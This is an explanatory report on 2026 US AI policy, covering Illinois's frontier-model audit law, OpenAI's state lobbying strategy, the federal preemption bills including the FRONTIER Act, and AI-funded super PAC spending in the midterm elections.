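The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act, which requires it to publish a framework, follow it and report on each new model. A different section requires the company to report incidents on time, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether it does. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied," explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether its senior safety staff have real authority.

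The main limitation is that the company writes the framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but calls the audit relatively modest because it doesn't evaluate a model's capabilities or decide whether the safeguards are good enough. It also points out that several existing frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, if a company writes that it "may" consult outside experts, an auditor can't fault it for not doing so.

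An audit might settle only some of the questions about OpenAI's disputed risk ratings. If OpenAI's framework in Illinois included its promise to rate each new model's risks from one to three, an auditor would have to examine the company's files and say whether it had kept that promise. But the auditor wouldn't have to say whether a model OpenAI rated one should have been rated three.

The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. But it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which could make a critical finding hard to document. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

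Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, whereas SB 1047 would have provided the full report. A bad audit doesn't automatically stop the company from releasing a model, but it gives the attorney general evidence for a fine, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

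### Whether there are enough auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of SB 315. Much of the rest of the industry opposed it, including the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. The NYU center reports that they considered the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet, another trade group, told a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

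The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had a similar worry. He said he saw nothing in the first draft to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Senators then added rules on who could do the audits, what they should include and how to protect a company's secrets. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

There is a shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few candidates to qualify at first, because accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. But few people will train for the job until companies have to hire for it, so waiting for the profession to develop before requiring audits could delay them indefinitely. The NYU center argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors and developers enough time to prepare, and that the law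 will encourage the profession to grow.

The lack of safety standards also matters less for this audit than for a more ambitious one, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if experts disagree about what makes a model safe. But checking only whether a company kept its promises makes the audit less useful, since a company can follow a weak framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

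Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, objected that audits were too expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. This isn't convincing, since only companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have to hire an auditor. Kudon answered that $500 million soon won't be much money in AI. That may be true, but a company with that much revenue can presumably afford lawyers.

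Schweikert reports that the amendments drew on requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. The amendments loosened the bill by delaying its main deadline from 2027 to 2028, but tightened it by adding requirements to the safety framework and making large developers pay fees. There is no public breakdown of who requested which changes.

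### "Reverse federalism"

SB 315 fit a strategy that OpenAI was already pursuing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called it "reverse federalism" in a May 2026 Politico interview, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage several large states to pass matching laws that would together act as a national standard.

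Lehane said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt. If so, the decision rule predicts that OpenAI would try to make the laws less burdensome rather than stop them. He also said that OpenAI had been particularly successful at shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had outsized influence, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their own importance. Still, Lehane's claim is some of the most direct evidence so far that OpenAI influenced those laws.

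Lehane modeled the plan on what the technology industry had done about data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so lobbyists worked to get nearly identical laws through state legislatures. Politico reports that privacy advocates widely saw these laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they didn't let people sue over violations. The three AI safety laws don't let people sue either. Lehane said the comparison was unfair in one respect, because OpenAI was asking states for relatively strong rules.

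Critics worry that a weak standard will become permanent once enough states copy it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the laws might lead to stronger rules or lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards." The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, describes the strategy as backing permissive policies in the largest states.

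But copying can also spread a stricter rule. Kudon complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) instead lists independent audits among the three core elements that states should adopt, alongside safety frameworks and incident reports. Lehane also warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under OpenAI's version, then, private auditors would check companies' promises without state inspectors testing their models.

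OpenAI has kept expanding its state policy team. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the new hires include a Republican who once worked for the speaker of Georgia's House and will cover the Southeast. OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework that would write the state laws into national law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

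### Why OpenAI moved from a shield to an audit

Anthropic opposed the shield and supported the audit law, so only OpenAI's change of position needs explaining. It surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed. He told Politico he had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits.

Rivalry with Anthropic probably contributed to OpenAI's reversal. Anthropic's attack on SB 3444 left OpenAI defending a disaster-liability shield that even its closest competitor said it didn't want, and OpenAI disowned the shield about a month later. But legal experts were attacking the bill at the same time, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time," so Anthropic's criticism may not have been decisive.

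OpenAI was also worried about public opinion. In Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), Lehane warned that bad politics could crush AI companies if they didn't share the wealth they created. He told Politico that government rules give the public confidence in the technology. This explanation flatters the company by making its support for regulation sound like a response to the public, but it also fits the research on how companies forestall stricter rules.

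Illinois legislators seem to have been determined to pass some AI regulation. They cited Congress's inaction as a reason to go ahead, and Pritzker said at the signing that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests," according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The lopsided votes are weaker evidence of their resolve, because legislators can more easily vote for a safety bill when two of the companies it regulates have endorsed it. OpenAI also lost little by abandoning SB 3444, which experts told Munis in April was unlikely to pass.

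The law is also cheap to obey. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments until the audits begin. The largest fine for a single violation is $3 million, while the shield would have covered property damage of $1 billion or more, over 300 times as much. So OpenAI lost a chance at valuable protection but took on only a small new cost.

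Low cost can explain why OpenAI could accept the law, but not why it endorsed audits when it could have asked Illinois to copy California's law. The most likely explanation is that SB 3444 had become an embarrassment, some law was going to pass, and supporting audits improved OpenAI's reputation for little money. Calvin thought the change looked like "a deliberate reset" after the company realized that some of its earlier tactics weren't working. No internal documents are available to confirm this.

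On the available evidence, SB 315 is a case of influence rather than capture. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape or promote the law, but it is stricter than California's and New York's, and the trade groups that tried to keep audits out of it lost. A better test of OpenAI's commitment would be whether it now lobbies California and New York to add audits, since its strategy calls for states to have matching laws.

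## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

OpenAI worked on state laws because it considered Congress deadlocked. Meanwhile, the White House, some Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry were trying to override state AI laws at the federal level. They tried a budget bill and a defense bill, then an executive order and the courts, and finally a bipartisan bill that offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed preemption in any form.

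### Two attempts through must-pass bills

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's main tax and spending bill. The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain fiscal measures by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The moratorium would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary fraud statutes. It would have overridden the rest and replaced them with "essentially nothing," according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*.

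State officials of both parties objected to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought it was too blunt. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the ban, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

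Supporters next tried to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, which can carry proposals that would fail by themselves because Congress passes it almost every year. In a November 26 letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, the signers told the leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed adding a moratorium to the bill. They also opposed an executive order that the White House was already preparing. The moratorium didn't become law, but President Trump signed the order two weeks after the letter.

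### What the executive order could and couldn't do

Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws were deemed "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some Republicans opposed it.

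The order could not preempt any state law, because a president has no power to do so alone. An executive order instructs federal officials, and a state law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the signing. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can write the override into a statute explicitly. Congress can't order a state legislature not to pass laws, as the Supreme Court held in 2018 in a case about sports betting, but it can give companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, which has much the same effect.

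The Justice Department's task force has to convince a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Since Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, there is little federal law for California's SB 53 to conflict with. The task force could argue instead that a state law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak, but these arguments depend heavily on the details of each law.

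The Federal Trade Commission tried a related theory in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement doesn't bind courts, which were reluctant to infer preemption in the tobacco cases.

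The funding condition leaves a state's AI law in force but threatens to withhold federal money if the state keeps it. Congress can pay states to adopt policies that it couldn't impose on them, as long as the conditions are clear, related to the program and not so harsh that a state has no real choice. A federal agency can add conditions only if Congress gave it the authority. The money here comes from a $42.5 billion program for building broadband networks, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress created the program in 2021, well before the fight over state AI laws, so a state that lost money would have a reasonable case against the condition. The threat covers only "non-deployment" funds, which are what a state has left after paying for the networks.

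The order doesn't seem to have deterred many legislatures. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that states were regulating AI more six months after the order. The Illinois legislature had just passed its audit law. State bills had become narrower than in earlier years, but Levy attributes that to governors who had vetoed or derailed the broad versions.

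### Colorado rewrites its law

The campaign has come closest to a victory in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a milder law based mostly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

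The challengers therefore got much of what a court victory could have given them, without the risk of losing. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, since the legislature had amended the same law before. The episode also set no precedent that the task force could use against the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. As of late November, neither the task force nor the trade commission's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption.

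### The June draft: preemption in exchange for federal rules

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that also fought the New York and Illinois bills, praised the framework's urgency but warned that overly restrictive rules could invite legal challenges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought the framework offered little protection. The framework was only a set of recommendations, and any bill based on it would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

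Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him. Bullock reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, motivated her. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

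The table compares the main legislative versions.

| Version | State rules it would block | For how long | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | nearly all laws aimed at AI | 10 years | essentially none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | 3 years | safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits |
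| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | new duties on AI developers in three areas | no end date | the same, plus emergency orders to stop a model |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | rules weaker than the federal ones | full text not released | full text not released |

The draft's heaviest duties would have applied to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also have preempted a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content.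 Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

Nobody could say exactly how much else the draft would have preempted. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have had no firm precedent for interpreting it. Some commentators thought the clause covered only the three frontier safety laws and future laws like them, but Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, yet he still thought its preemption made it worse than no bill.

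Opposition came from nearly every direction:

- The House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) recounts.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI safety rules, had already started running ads in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.
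- The Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption.
- Industry and labor groups objected too, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, used the word "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.
- The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, as noted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

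### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses. Judging from its text, several of its terms are tougher than those in the state laws it would displace (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

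The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A well-funded startup with relatively little revenue could qualify, though it would fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

Any loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified, though it fell outside California's definition.

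Large developers need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also need a federally licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment.

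The federal rules set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. The maximum in Illinois is $3 million, for a repeat violation. State attorneys general can opt in to enforce the federal rules.

The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders suspending the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would last 45 days at first and could then be extended for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Willfully violating an order could mean up to ten years in prison.

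Developers might also want one provision of the emergency power, which would make it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12, after the draft but before the bill, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock criticized that decision for its lack of due process. Under the bill, a company facing a similar order on catastrophic-risk grounds would get a hearing and could go to court.

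The verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, unless their willful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. This immunity removes one of the few things that might stop a verifier from approving whatever its client does. The bill relies on licensing instead. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

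### The preemption clause and its gaps

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosures, third-party audits or incident reporting. The sponsors aimed to preempt only what the bill replaces. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and control over what state agencies buy.

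Under these exceptions, California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on general laws, and so could negligence suits in Illinois. The bill has no section on whistleblowers and doesn't list them among the preempted subjects, so the stronger Illinois protections should also survive.

But all three target laws were passed before the bill, so a state could argue that they impose no "new" obligations. Trahan's summary suggests otherwise, but a court might give more weight to the clause's text.

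The clause also covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above the computing threshold. For disclosures and audits, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk may close this gap, since it mentions only frontier models. The clause has no such limit for incident reporting, so a state might be unable to make a smaller developer report a dangerous failure even though federal law wouldn't require a report. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so any change it made would widen the gap.

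The three-year limit was also gone, so Congress would have had to pass another law to end the preemption. That can take a long time, as the tobacco laws show.

The narrower clause won over some critics of the June draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, though that doesn't prove CCIA opposed it. The bill's design is close to the federal framework OpenAI had proposed.

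### From ceiling to floor

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, Trahan released a new outline that replaces the clause with floor preemption. The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

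A federal floor would deny companies most of what they wanted from preemption, because they would have to meet the federal rules and any stricter ones that states added. It would also be unclear what "more protective" means. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but fined companies far less than the federal law does, a court could call the state law stronger or weaker, depending on whether it looked at each duty separately or at the law as a whole.

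Over successive versions, supporters of preemption have offered more federal regulation in exchange for less preemption. This fits the prediction that companies that lose in the states will go to Congress and find it hard to win there. So far, it doesn't look like regulatory capture.

### The patchwork argument and the $600 billion estimate

The main argument for preemption is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. In support, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

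The $600 billion is a gain to the federal budget, not what companies would save on lawyers and paperwork. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because AI would spread faster without state laws and make the economy more productive. Both steps rest on CCIA's own assumptions. The federal government collects about 17% of the country's economic output in taxes, so $561 billion in revenue roughly implies an additional $3.3 trillion in output over the decade, or nearly 1% of everything the country produces. If state laws slowed adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, the revenue would be roughly half as large. Because the estimate covers only the federal budget, it also leaves out whatever harm the laws prevent.

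The frontier safety laws can't account for much of this. They apply to a handful of companies and are very similar, partly because OpenAI and others wanted them to be. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest version everywhere, such as by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on hiring, lending, health care and chatbots, where a business may face several definitions of the same thing. But the 2026 bills, the form of preemption that has come closest to bipartisan support, leave states free to regulate most uses of AI, so they would do little about the part of the patchwork that probably costs the most.

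CCIA could fairly answer that three similar laws are only the start. If ten more states required audits with different forms and rules for auditors, costs would rise without making anyone much safer. That is a good reason for a common audit standard, but it doesn't justify banning state audits while no federal ones exist.

### The race with China

Supporters of preemption also argue that state rules will slow American developers and help China catch up. This would be a serious argument against a rule that delayed each new model for months while a state agency reviewed it, but no state has such a rule. The existing laws mostly require paperwork and, in Illinois, audits. Anthropic's view is that SB 53 formalized existing practice, which makes a large slowdown hard to believe.

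The federal government interrupted Fable 5 in June, and no state safety law is known to have caused a comparable interruption. The FRONTIER Act would make federal intervention more predictable, but it would also give the federal government the power to halt development, which none of the three states has. Anyone mainly worried about speed should therefore care more about what the rules require than about which government writes them.

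### States as the only working regulators

Opponents of preemption answer that Congress has done almost nothing to regulate AI, so overriding the states would leave nobody regulating it. Carson calls state legislators a backstop that has protected families while Congress stalled. The record of 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him. The binding American rules on frontier models and the first big lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack both came from states.

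Bullock agrees that preemption without a replacement would be a mistake, but he thinks opponents overrate what states can do. Illinois can require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. In California, xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards only in general terms. New York's new office can write rules, but he doubts a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He also argues that the federal government will eventually have to handle the most serious risks and needs years to build the staff and expertise, so it should start now.

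This is a good case for federal regulation, but a much weaker one for a ceiling. The Commerce Department can hire experts and license auditors while state laws remain in force. A ceiling adds the risk that the department does the job badly and no state is allowed to make up for it. Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. State attorneys general who opted in could sue a company for breaking the federal rules, but they couldn't make the department write good ones.

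## Spending by AI companies and investors in the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress was rejecting preemption, AI investors, executives and companies were spending money to influence who would sit in the next Congress. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). This was a small part of total spending, since advertising in House and Senate races topped $4 billion, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Roughly a third of the AI money went into a single House primary in New York.

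### A method borrowed from crypto

AI companies and investors took their plan from the cryptocurrency industry and its super PAC, Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built a very large fund before the 2024 elections. It used the money to punish candidates who favored rules the industry disliked, and to help allies and possible allies in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year. A major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, later became law.

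The fund doesn't have to punish legislators often, because if they believe it ended one career, each of them may hesitate to sponsor a bill. Most of its other spending goes in small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy and says it rewards loyalty and raises the fund's published win rate.

### Who paid

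Leading the Future, the first large political network focused on AI, started in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake. Its lead super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for pro-data-center candidates in mid-October 2026. The network wants one federal framework for AI that would override stricter state rules.

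The Public First network started a few months later to oppose it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, oversees three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads the nonprofit. The network wants stronger safeguards and has fought preemption, but Carson told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

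The table gives the main disclosed gifts.

| Giver | Amount | Recipient | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million each | Leading the Future | their own |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million each | Leading the Future | their own |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 | Leading the Future | his own |
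| Perplexity, an AI company | $100,000 | Leading the Future | the company's |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | the company's, barred from elections |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Public First super PAC | his own |
| Other Anthropic employees | about $2.4 million | Public First's three super PACs | their own |

News reports often call Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed," which fairly describes the Brockmans' role, but OpenAI itself is not among these donors. Some employees of AI companies gave to the side their employer's leaders seemed to oppose. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $250,000 to Public First from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee.

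Both networks announced fundraising totals well above what their super PACs reported. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the total in the super PACs' filings at $80.8 million. Some of the difference may be money for an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, but its three super PACs had taken in about $30 million by the end of September.

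Meta funded its own super PACs in Texas and California and, with Google, backed another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an anonymous tracker, put early spending by two Meta-funded groups at $1.6 million, far less than either main network spent.

Companies spent more on lobbying than on elections. Federal lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic each set company records in early 2026. Anthropic set up an ordinary PAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and may each give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

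### The conditions on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement (2026) listed the policies the company hoped to promote and didn't mention any limit on election spending. Many news organizations assumed the money would pay for campaign ads.

In April, a spokesperson told the news site Transformer that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using its gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it stated that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

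The gifts could still help Public First in elections, though less directly. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the confusion was useful because politicians and other donors thought a rich company was backing the network's campaign spending. Education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Such ads don't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules.

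Those rules create another indirect benefit. A nonprofit of this kind can spend on elections as long as that isn't its primary activity, which people have usually taken to mean less than half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on elections without reaching half. Without Anthropic's money, it would have had to spend some of those donors' money on education.

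### The primary of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and he was the only candidate it spent money to oppose in 2026. The rest of its $37.6 million went to supporting candidates. The network supported the version of the act that Governor Hochul signed, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher one.

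Sledge puts the two networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. Later filings raise the total to about $23.2 million, because Transformer now counts $15 million from Jobs and Democracy in his favor. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes other pro-safety groups and finds $19 million spent for Bores, more than twice the $8 million spent against him.

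AI-funded ads elsewhere often avoided the subject of AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called House candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and alluded to technology only in a line about investing in Texas to beat China (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Avoiding the subject was probably sensible, since AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of voters' priorities that Rogelberg cites. In Manhattan, however, the spending drew so much attention that the companies became a campaign issue.

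Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher told the AI companies that night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centers and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Even if Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, the winner also supported regulation.

Leading the Future said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores said the race had moved AI to the forefront of politics (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired, because Bores was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade group Chamber of Progress,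 said Public First had failed too, since it wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

Calvin may be right about the backlash, but $19 million in support would have helped most little-known candidates. Lasher was also the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him. The race therefore can't show that $8 million of attack ads either defeated Bores or helped him.

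### The general election

The AI networks cut their spending after the primaries. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

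Sledge and the campaign finance experts he interviewed attribute the retreat to public anger over data centers and jobs. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A less dramatic explanation for part of the retreat is that a few million dollars matter much more in a primary than in a Senate race where the parties are already spending heavily. But that would have been equally true in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched with around $100 million.

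These are the competitive races in which the two networks' results are known. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What the network did | Spending | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future supported Darline Graham (R) | $5.2 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
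| Alabama 2nd District | Public First supported Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First supported Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Another group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million supporting Republicans in the Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate races, and all four lost.

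These results reflect the Democratic landslide more than they reflect AI. Half of Leading the Future's money supported Republicans, who lost seats they had been expected to hold. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Two groups that wanted more regulation, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. That record is also less impressive if most of the 11 were Republicans, because Republicans lost widely that year.

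Gage, using Transformer's tracker, found that super PACs favoring safety rules or opposing the AI industry spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the other side, so it is also misleading to say that the industry drowned out its critics. Citation Needed later gave a higher figure for Leading the Future, $37.6 million, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

### Why the win rates mislead

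As of July, candidates supported by Leading the Future had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries, and those supported by Public First had won 10 of 11. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that this was because AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

The crypto figures show how much this matters. A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be:

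- Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite, it won 74 of 74.
- Where the race was competitive, it won 10 of 18, or 56%.

A group can reach almost any win rate by supporting candidates in safe seats. If it loses all five close races it enters but also supports 45 certain winners, its win rate is 90%. The share of its spending that goes to winning races is harder to inflate. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to races it lost, including most of the $64 million that crypto groups spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

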